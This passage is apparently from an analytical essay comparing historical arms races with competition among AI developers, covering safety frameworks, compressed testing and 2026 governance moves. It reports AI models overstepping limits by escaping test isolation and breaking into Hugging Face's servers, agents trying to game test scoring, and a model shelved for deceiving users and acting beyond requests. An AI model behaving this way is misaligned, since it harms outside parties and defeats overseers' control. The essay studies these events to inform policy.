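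In March 1909 Tirpitz admitted placing the contracts early. He said he had done so to get a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started work to avoid dismissing its men. But the ships did not enter service early. German yards needed 36 to 40 months to build a large ship, because the navy kept changing designs and the combine that made nearly all the armour delivered it late. British visitors who admired the factories had not noticed these delays.

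The Admiralty could have reached a calmer conclusion. Its previous attaché, Philip Dumas, later wrote that he had told it in August 1908 that the Germans were starting early almost entirely for business reasons. But officials did not want to risk the country's safety by relying on that explanation. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was not what the Germans said they intended but "what they can do when the need arises", a clear description of the security dilemma. On the Admiralty's own forecast of British construction, Britain would have led by 18 ships to 10.

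### Whether the naval race led to war

Germany could not keep up with Britain. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, four short of Tirpitz's ratio. The German government struggled to raise taxes for more ships, and more and more critics wanted the money spent on the army, which Germany enlarged from 1912. Richard Haldane, the British war minister, visited Berlin in February 1912 to explore limiting both fleets. The German chancellor wanted better relations with Britain, but Tirpitz could block any agreement, and neither country would accept one that left it worse off.

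The naval race had therefore slackened about two years before the war. A statistical study that follows rivals for five years would still count it as an arms race that ended in war, although Britain went to war over Germany's invasions of Belgium and France. In Bönker's account for 1914-1918-online, the naval race did not cause the decision for war. Diplomats had learned to set it aside, but the distrust it left made compromise harder. Losing the race also added to German leaders' panic about their country's place in the world, which helps to explain the risks they took in July 1914.

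1914-1918-online's *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* argues that the Anglo-German naval race played a direct part in bringing about the First World War. It also cites David Stevenson, David Herrmann and Annika Mombauer, who found stronger evidence that the competition between armies was a cause. Many historians of the Royal Navy, however, now doubt that Germany dominated British naval policy as much as earlier writers thought. If they are right, part of the apparent race was Britain maintaining a fleet for its whole empire.

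The evidence that the race hardened alliances is mixed. Britain reached agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, before the worst of the competition, so the panic of 1909 cannot explain them, though the earlier German laws may have contributed. The later ties are easier to connect with the race. According to World History Encyclopedia's *The Anglo-German Arms Race*, Britain promised in 1912, the year the talks in Berlin failed, to form an expeditionary force of 150,000 men that could go to France if needed.

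Germany would have done better with a smaller fleet. It built its navy to win concessions from Britain, but Britain outbuilt it and drew closer to Germany's enemies. A smaller fleet would have given Britain less reason to do either, and Germany could have spent the money on its army or left it with taxpayers. Glaser examined the German navy among other cases, most of which he judged suboptimal. Britain's response is easier to defend, because the country depended on imported food and could not survive losing control of the sea. Britain needed to stay ahead, but it relied on a mistaken forecast when it ordered eight ships in a single year, and it did not need to order that many so quickly.

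### The missile gap

Fifty years later, the United States made a much larger error of the same kind. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks it launched the first two satellites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing such missiles. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, compare what American intelligence agencies then forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have:

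| | Actual launchers | Forecast by most agencies, early 1960 | Forecast by the US Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

When the agencies made this forecast, they had not identified a single launch site. They knew the Soviet Union was still testing its first missile and assumed it would deploy many of them. But the missile was too cumbersome, so Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. Khrushchev's boasts hid this weakness and gave Americans a reason to build more.

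Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense in January 1961 and looked into the missile gap. He told reporters that there was one, "but it's in our favor", as he recalled in WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. He believed that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith. That September, US intelligence agencies cut their count of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret estimate that the State Department has since published. The Air Force still put the number at about 50. The agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963 proved correct.

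Better information did not stop the build-up. McNamara (1963) told America's allies that the number of nuclear warheads on alert had more than doubled in 24 months. However, the programme made the American force safer. In 1961 almost all of it stood at fixed, unprotected bases that a surprise attack could have destroyed. Two years later, much of it was dispersed, in protected silos or hidden in submarines, which reduced the pressure to fire first in a crisis.

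*Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) stated that the United States kept more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, and that 400 of them would be enough to kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Even if a surprise attack destroyed four fifths of the weapons on alert, the remaining 440 would exceed that number. McNamara defended this surplus by saying that a government must plan for the "worst plausible case". If both sides plan that way, each arms against a rival stronger than the one it actually faces.

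Analysts still disagree about whether exaggeration drove the whole competition. An essay in The New York Review of Books argued that American experts usually overestimated the Soviet threat and then demanded weapons to meet it. Wohlstetter (1974) reviewed the forecasts that two defence secretaries had given Congress and found that, after the missile gap, the United States had regularly underestimated future Soviet forces. The false alarm about Soviet strength was followed by an American lead, which the Soviet Union spent the decade trying to close. Soviet leaders rejected an American proposal in 1964 to freeze both arsenals, because a freeze would have kept them behind. The Soviet force grew from four launchers in mid-1961 to about 1,250 missiles in 1970.

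### Several warheads on one missile

By the late 1960s, the two countries were approaching equality, and both were interested in limits. The United States was also developing missiles known as MIRVs, which could each send several warheads to separate targets. Such missiles favour whoever attacks first. In *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, Kieninger (2016) used American records to trace how the US government decided to go ahead with them anyway.

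President Johnson authorised the programme in 1965. Officials presented it as a precaution against Soviet missile defences, since several warheads can overwhelm a defence that might stop one, but this was not the only motive. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a secret 1976 history from an American weapons laboratory. It lists the "enhancement of a first-strike capability" among the expected benefits and acknowledges that the missiles "probably contributed to an escalation of the arms race".

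McNamara and the State Department had opposed the American programme to put several warheads on each missile because they expected the Soviet Union to copy it. The first American flight test took place in August 1968, days before Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia and ended hopes for early arms talks. In 1969, Gerard Smith, who ran the US arms control agency, urged President Nixon to have both sides stop where they were. There was little time, because satellites or radar could detect flight tests, but once testing was complete, nobody could tell how many warheads a missile carried without inspecting it, and the Soviet Union refused inspections. By June 1969, the United States had made seven flight tests of its land-based version and planned 21 more over the next year.

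Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger chose to continue because they thought technology could restore an American advantage that they could not afford to regain by building more missiles. John Foster, a senior Pentagon official quoted in Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, also argued that the programme would strengthen the American position in the talks. For a few years it seemed to work. An interim agreement in 1972 allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, but the White House calculated that the United States would have about 5,900 warheads to the Soviet Union's 3,700.

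The Soviet Union deployed its own multiple-warhead missiles in 1974. By 1978–79, it had almost 500 of them on land, carrying more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on American land-based missiles (Podvig, 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*). The United States still had more warheads in total, but its land-based missiles seemed vulnerable. Soviet engineers had started work on the new missiles in 1969 and 1970, soon after the American tests began. The timing is consistent with a response to the United States, although Soviet leaders were also arguing fiercely among themselves about what kind of force to build.

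American officials began to fear a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy nearly all their land-based missiles. In 1978, intelligence agencies projected that within ten years only about 17 of 1,000 American silos would survive an attack with two warheads aimed at each. The forecast depended on how accurate Soviet missiles were, since a hardened silo can survive a near miss. The agencies believed that half the warheads on the latest Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. According to Soviet test records, the distance was about 350 to 400 metres. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier.

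The Soviet Union did not decide until 1983 to develop missiles as accurate as the Americans feared. By then the United States had responded with two new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and a missile defence programme.

Soviet officers made a similar mistake. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that they saw from satellite photographs that American silos were thinly covered and close together. They reasoned that a force so easy to destroy must be meant to fire first. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had chosen hardened silos so that its missiles could survive an attack and retaliate. His data are better evidence of the missiles' capabilities than of Soviet intentions, because an accurate missile in a hardened silo can be used for attack or retaliation.

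### The 1972 limit on missile defence

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to two missile defence sites. Nixon had planned twelve for the United States. The two countries reduced the limit to one site each in 1974. The United States ran its site, in North Dakota, for less than two years, and left the treaty in 2002.

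Limiting missile defences can make people safer, because a large defence makes a first strike more tempting and gives the rival a reason to build more missiles to get through it. Kissinger told the Senate that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". It saved both sides the cost of competing to build defences. The arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, in *Robert S. McNamara, Arms Control Hero*, credits McNamara's earlier warnings with helping to persuade Soviet leaders.

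The treaty also removed the main defensive argument for missiles with several warheads, since neither country would now have a large defence to overwhelm, but both kept deploying them. This suggests the programmes had gained other purposes, such as destroying the rival's silos, and supporters who no longer needed the original reason. Kissinger changed his mind. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 1983 he called the disproportion between warheads and launchers the main cause of instability and saw no real remedy except "to eliminate multiple warheads".

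The missile competition produced waste, danger and deterrence at different points. Submarines and protected silos made a surprise attack less attractive, and they would probably have been worth buying even without the false alarm of 1957. Multiple warheads gave the United States a brief advantage and then made the balance more dangerous. Even so, a Soviet first strike in the early 1980s would have been close to suicidal, because American submarines and bombers would have survived to retaliate.

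The American nuclear arsenal is another of Glaser's cases. A ban on flight tests of missiles with multiple warheads would have been the better policy in 1968 or 1969, when satellites could still have verified it. Kieninger calls the decision against such a ban a self-defeating mistake. But his evidence is mainly American and cannot establish that Soviet leaders would have accepted a ban that left the United States with test results they lacked.

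### British rearmament in the 1930s

The usual counterexample is the arms race of the 1930s, in which Germany did intend to attack. Germany announced in March 1935 that it had an air force and would conscript soldiers. Britain first tried both to arm and to negotiate a limit. In June 1935, it agreed that Germany could have a navy 35 percent as large as Britain's, about half the share Tirpitz had wanted. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

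British and French leaders hoped to arm just enough to deter Hitler and make him negotiate, according to History News Network. The best evidence that this could work comes from the summer of 1938, when he threatened Czechoslovakia. His generals told him that an invasion would bring war with Britain, France and possibly the Soviet Union, and that Germany could not win it. At Munich in September, he accepted a settlement instead of invading. But the settlement gave him the Czech borderlands, so it is unclear whether he would have backed down if Britain and France had refused him.

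The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, hoped that settling the political dispute would end the arms race. Instead, Britain, France, Italy, the United States and the Soviet Union all stepped up their arms programmes. A year later Hitler attacked Poland, knowing that his rivals were gaining on him.

Many people conclude that Britain should have started rearming sooner. If it had begun in 1933, Hitler would have faced a stronger opponent at every step, and his generals' warnings might have carried more weight. But he might have realised sooner that time was against him and attacked earlier. An earlier war against a less prepared Germany could still have been better for Britain than the one it fought, but deterrence would have failed.

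Weapons also deter only if the other side expects their owner to use them. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France had the stronger army and did nothing. More British aircraft might not have changed France's decision. Ordering aircraft earlier also meant getting older designs. The Royal Air Force received its first Spitfire fighters in August 1938, and a large order in 1934 would have filled its squadrons with biplanes.

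Rearmament helped Britain survive the Second World War but did not prevent it. Without the fighters and radar stations built in the late 1930s, the country might have lost the Battle of Britain in 1940. A study that measured only whether war broke out would count this build-up as a failure.

Glaser did not examine British rearmament, but it seems to pass his test. Britain faced a greedy government, and the other policies it tried, a naval limit and concessions at Munich, did not satisfy Hitler. An alliance with the Soviet Union might have been better still, although it would have supplemented rearmament. A state can also fail Glaser's test by arming too little. In his review for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, Thomas Pankratz reports Glaser's point that a state endangers its own security if it does not arm when its situation calls for it. Britain before 1935 may be an example.

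The German build-up is the clearer failure. By 1938, Hitler's advisers were telling him that Germany could achieve security but not supremacy, and a government that wanted only security could have settled for that.

### What three famous cases can support

Historians return to these cases because two preceded world wars and the third could have ended in nuclear war. Rivalries that ended peacefully attract less attention. Britain and France also competed at sea in the nineteenth century, as the encyclopedia article *Arms Race* notes, and did not go to war with each other. Arms races therefore seem fairly safe when judged by that case and the Cold War, but dangerous when judged by the ones that preceded the wars of 1914 and 1939.

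The records are also uneven. Seligmann can show that the Admiralty believed its forecast, but the surviving papers do not explain why it took the worst view of the German contracts. Much of Podvig's technical data comes from the papers of a single Soviet official. Historians know more about American decisions than Soviet ones, which can make the United States look like the country that set the pace.

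Glaser's question adds a difficulty because a historian has to compare what a government did with something it never tried. Without the German fleet, Britain might have stayed out of the war in 1914, or it might still have fought for Belgium and France. A test ban in 1969 might have kept thousands of warheads off Soviet and American missiles, or the Soviet Union might have signed it and withdrawn once its engineers were ready to test.

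## Records of weapons and AI systems rushed into use

Accident inquiries, audits and leaked documents can show whether people who feared a rival skipped precautions. A case supports the objection about haste only if someone cut testing or broke a safety rule because of a rival, and harm resulted. The motive is usually the hardest part to establish, because officials and executives may be hurrying as much for an anniversary, an election or a product launch as to beat a competitor.

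Rushing a weapon into use does not always end badly, and successes attract fewer inquiries than failures. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellites in 1957, the US Navy brought forward Polaris, its first submarine-launched ballistic missile, by about three years. The first submarine to carry it went on patrol in November 1960, and the missile made a surprise attack on the United States less attractive. However, Graham Spinardi's history *From Polaris to Trident* (1994) describes a fault that could have stopped many of the early warheads from exploding, though it did no visible harm because none were ever fired in war.

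### An explosion on a Soviet launch pad

Three weeks before that patrol, an R-16 missile blew up on its launch pad at Baikonur in Soviet Kazakhstan. Soviet leaders were waiting for the R-16 and had only four launchers for their first missile, which was cumbersome. Crews could fire the R-16 more quickly after an order than the older missile, but its two propellants were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other.

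Asif Siddiqi describes the accident in *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), a history published by NASA. On 23 October 1960, technicians found leaks and electrical faults in the missile while its tanks were full. The safe course was to drain it and take it off the pad, which would have meant a long delay. The commission in charge decided to repair it where it stood. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, sat nearby to hurry the work along, and many people who had no work to do on the missile also stayed near it. The next evening, about half an hour before the planned launch, an electrical switch in the wrong position started the upper stage's engine. Its flame burned into the full tanks below. The fire killed Nedelin and at least 73 others, and some estimates put the death toll above 120.

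Rivalry with the United States made the R-16 urgent, but its makers rushed to launch it that week because they wanted it to fly before 7 November, the anniversary of the Russian Revolution, and because they were competing with another Soviet design bureau that was building its own missile. A few weeks of repairs would hardly have affected the balance with the United States. The accident delayed the first flight until February 1961.

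The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and the Soviet press did not report the explosion until 1989. Engineers elsewhere who worked with similar fuels could not learn from it for almost thirty years.

### A missile defence deployed before it was tested

In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the US military to have a defence against long-range missiles in place by 2004. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system fires interceptors that are supposed to collide with an incoming warhead in space. The Missile Defense Agency met the deadline by developing, building and deploying the interceptors at the same time:

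| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2004 | The agency puts the first interceptor in a silo in Alaska |
| December 2004 and February 2005 | In two tests, the interceptor fails to leave its silo |
| September 2006 | An interceptor of the deployed type hits a target for the first time |
| January and December 2010 | An improved version, already in silos, misses in both of its first intercept tests |
| June 2014 | The improved version hits a target |
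| May 2017 | The system first hits a target resembling an intercontinental missile |

The agency therefore relied on the system for almost 13 years before testing it against the kind of missile it was built to stop. In *Missile Defense Agency Fields Initial Capability but Falls Short of Original Goals* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that time pressure had led the agency to deploy interceptors before testing the system from end to end, and that poor quality control made the performance of some of them doubtful. In 2012, the GAO reported that the cost of showing that the improved version worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

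Firing more interceptors makes up for some unreliability, but only if they fail for separate reasons. If each has a 50 percent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, four interceptors have a 94 percent chance of stopping a warhead. If the 50 percent instead reflects an even chance that all of them share a disabling fault, firing four is no better than firing one. Engineers traced the second failure in 2010 to a shared fault of this kind, a design problem that let vibration upset the guidance system.

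Bush was worried mainly about North Korea, which had fired a missile over Japan in 1998. This was hardly an arms race, because North Korea was far weaker and had its own reasons for building missiles. A president's deadline and fear of a future threat were enough to put deployment ahead of testing. Supporters could argue that an unreliable defence was better than none, and the United States put the system on alert when North Korea tested long-range missiles in 2006. Nobody has died because of the shortcuts. The documented harm is wasted money, but there was also a danger that a president who trusted the system too much would take greater risks in a crisis.

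### Danzig's warning and the Pentagon's AI strategy

In *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the think tank CNAS, former US Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig accepted that the American military had good reasons to want better technology than its rivals, but argued that "superiority is not synonymous with security". A military that deploys a complex system early may not know how it will fail or how it will interact with an opponent's systems. A pathogen or computer virus that escapes from one country can also harm all the others.

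Suppose three rival militaries each deploy a system with a 2 percent chance per year of causing a disaster that harms everyone. The chance of at least one disaster in ten years is about 45 percent. If one military halves its own risk by testing for longer, the chance falls only to about 40 percent. Danzig therefore wanted rivals to share information about accidents and plan for them together, even while they competed. He also doubted that keeping a person in charge of each decision would be enough, because that person often depends on what the machines report and has little time to question it. His report argues what could go wrong but does not count how often haste has caused such accidents.

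The US defence department has since shifted towards adopting AI faster. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system behave as its makers and users intend. In the strategy, Hegseth described military AI as a race and told officials to make new commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that could waive internal rules that were slowing adoption, including some on testing and certification.

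Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon office that oversees weapons testing from 94 people to 46 in May 2025. MIT Technology Review reported that he presented this as a way to reduce bureaucracy and save money, so competition with China was not the main stated reason. The 2026 strategy is clearer about its motive, and it makes haste a policy, but it doesn't show what happened when people followed it. Whether a 30-day limit is reckless also depends on the task, because a faulty summary of a supply contract does much less damage than a faulty list of targets.

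### What AI companies promised about careless rivals

Two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have policies that require stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. In 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both included an exception that the companies might use if a rival took fewer precautions.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

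That last condition slows a decline in standards but doesn't stop it, because the less careful company still determines how far the other can lower its own. Suppose OpenAI and a rival both test for ten weeks. If the rival cut its tests to four weeks, OpenAI could cut its own to five. If the rival then went down to two, OpenAI could go down to three.

Anthropic's policy in 2025 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The reasoning works for some kinds of harm, since criminals who can already get help with a weapon from one company's model gain little from a second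 unguarded model. It fails for accidents, because each careless company adds its own chance of disaster, as each military does in the example about Danzig's argument.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause training on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0 of its safety policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, and it promised to publish regular reports on the risks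 of its models.

Companies seldom say so openly that competition has changed their safety policy. But the promise Anthropic gave up was about the future, and Kaplan's explanation is not evidence that the company shortened any particular test.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and in August the company said it would revise that framework to cover training as well as release. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) stated on OpenAI's behalf that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard. This commitment is firmer than Anthropic's February policy because it does not depend on who is leading the race, but OpenAI decides for itself which risks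 are unacceptable.

### Shorter tests before release

Employees and testers have described several releases in which competition seems to have reduced work on safety. Google's chatbot Bard is an early example, released in March 2023, a few months after the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT had alarmed Google's leaders. Bloomberg reported that some employees who tried Bard before its release had urged the company not to launch it, and that the manager responsible for AI governance had overruled her team's finding that it was not ready. Google replied that responsible AI remained a priority. The manager said that other senior staff had taken part in the decision to release Bard as a limited experiment with warnings.

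OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to release it before the conference. According to The Washington Post, the company compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and sent invitations to a launch party before the tests had shown the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

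In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient, and its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

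Both sides could be right. In an hour, a program can run a set of questions that would take a person weeks, so a shorter test may cover more of the known dangers. Automation helps less with unfamiliar dangers, which people may find only after using a model for a long time. The number of days alone is not enough to determine whether safety fell, but the tester's experience with GPT-4 suggests that a short testing period can miss dangers even if the standard tests all finish on time.

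Most of this evidence comes from anonymous employees, who may be unusually unhappy with their company. The evidence that rushing caused harm is even weaker. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to beat Google. OpenAI denied that it was responsible for his death. Even if a court found that the model contributed to his death, it would have to decide whether longer testing would have revealed the problem and led the company to fix it.

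### The break-in at Hugging Face

The harm is much better documented in a July 2026 incident, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full abilities. The models got around the barriers meant to isolate them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained complete control of at least one machine. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

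There is good evidence that OpenAI's precautions were too weak. The company conceded in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that it lacked safeguards its own framework called for. The New York Times later reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems, as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

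It is less clear how much competition contributed. OpenAI was releasing models quickly in a crowded market, and managers under that pressure might well give less time to warnings, but none of these reports shows that a competitor was the reason for a particular decision. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta also reported an incident. Competition may have made all three companies careless, or they may have had similar failures because they underestimated the abilities of a new kind of system and had trouble containing it.

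The harm to Hugging Face happened during a test, so more testing alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI lacked a secure place to run the test. A rule requiring longer testing before release, but not better isolation, could have given the models more time to escape.

### Models that companies held back

After the break-in, OpenAI did slow down. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some research could not resume until engineers had moved it to more secure computers, and the company said this had caused "great cost and delays". It also postponed the release of its next model, Astra, which it came to regard as its first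 with a critical level of hacking ability.

Some of the new precautions put a company at a lasting disadvantage if its rivals don't adopt them. OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models took about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that work needs 100 chips, monitoring needs another 20. A rival that did no monitoring could do without those 20 chips or use them to develop its own models faster.

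OpenAI provided the clearest case of restraint on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the company's explanation that the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Its decision counts against the claim that competition always forces companies to release what they have built.

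Several circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. The faults would also have affected paying customers, who have less use for a model that deceives them, and companies have a stronger commercial reason to protect customers than strangers. OpenAI was also under close scrutiny after the summer's incident, so the decision is better evidence of how a company behaves after a public failure than before one.

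The delay was also short, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* stated that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases, which is plausible given the paused training and the cancelled model. But OpenAI was still releasing models quickly. In September alone, it had released three and shelved a fourth.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would reduce the pressure to hurry, but Basu reported that the company was still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

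### The White House Accord

The day after OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving the model, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for:

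- Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for signs that they might hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the rest.

Some of these measures directly address the summer's failures. An outside auditor examining the barriers around OpenAI's hacking tests might have found the weaknesses before the models did, and a board committee might have been harder to dismiss than a worried employee.

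The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It mentions that its measures might one day become law but commits no one to enacting them. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop models. A company could pass every audit and still train its next model as fast as its computers allowed, so Gan predicts that such audits alone will not slow a race. An auditor's finding might delay a model, but only if the company chose to act on it. Chinese developers did not sign the accord, so it does not reassure an American company that fears losing to them.

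### The dialogue between the United States and China

Four days before the accord, the White House announced that the two governments would hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for dealing with serious incidents. China's State Council confirmed this in almost the same words, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would count as serious or what each side would have to tell the other. For instance, it was unclear whether either government would have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

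A crisis channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory's test and shut down part of a Chinese power grid, Chinese officials might take this for an attack. A prompt warning from Washington could persuade them to wait. The channel would work like the Cold War hotline, which helped Washington and Moscow talk in a crisis but did not limit how many missiles they built.

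In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a first step towards a common rule, since two governments can hardly agree on a safe level of capability if they measure it differently. But exchanging methods does not oblige anyone to use them or to hold back a model that fails.

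After Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement is broader, but Bessent did not define a major action or explain how either side could verify the other's compliance. Inspectors can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically, which makes such an agreement harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which they can count. Danzig's doubts about human control also apply to this agreement.

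The agreement concerns how the two militaries use AI, not how fast anyone develops it. Bessent said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. These restrictions may slow China down, but they do not commit the United States to a common rule, and they give China more reason to build its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it was still allowed to buy because it was trying to make its own.

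### A proposal for shared limits

AI companies had begun to discuss a common rule before the Shenzhen meeting. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had suggested an international body that could slow AI development, days after Anthropic called for an option to pause. In September, Lehane wrote that companies needed shared standards for when to slow or stop development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any major reinforcement learning run.

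On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Leading companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit, and the limits would change over time.

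This would slow development whenever capability got ahead of safety. If the companies could reach the next limit in two months but needed six months to demonstrate adequate safeguards, they would have to wait four months. If the safeguards were ready first, the limit would not delay them. A company that waited would also know that its competitors had to wait, which removes the reason Kaplan gave for avoiding unilateral promises.

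Capability is difficult to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the word that actually comes next a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, which falls to 5 if the model improves and gives that word a one-in-five chance. Companies could agree, for example, not to go below 5 until they had shown that their safeguards were adequate. Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that a company can calculate for any model that predicts text.

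Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to manipulate, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. For instance, a company could stop improving its model's predictions at the agreed limit and then train it by trial and error to write software or break into computers, which would make the model more dangerous without changing its perplexity.

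Limiting computing power instead might allow rapid progress to continue. Kaplan wrote that most of the recent gains in capability had come from better methods rather than more computing power. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used to train its models. Inspectors would therefore need access to a company's own records to enforce a limit.

OpenAI's proposal is the only one of these attempts at shared restraint that would limit speed, and in early December 2026 it was still just a proposal. Kaplan's reply improved its chances in one respect, because two direct competitors were now discussing how to measure what they might limit. They had not agreed on a measure, a first limit, who would judge the safeguards or what would happen to a company that cheated. The proposal also did not bind developers in China, so an American company that waited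 four months could still fear that others were not waiting.
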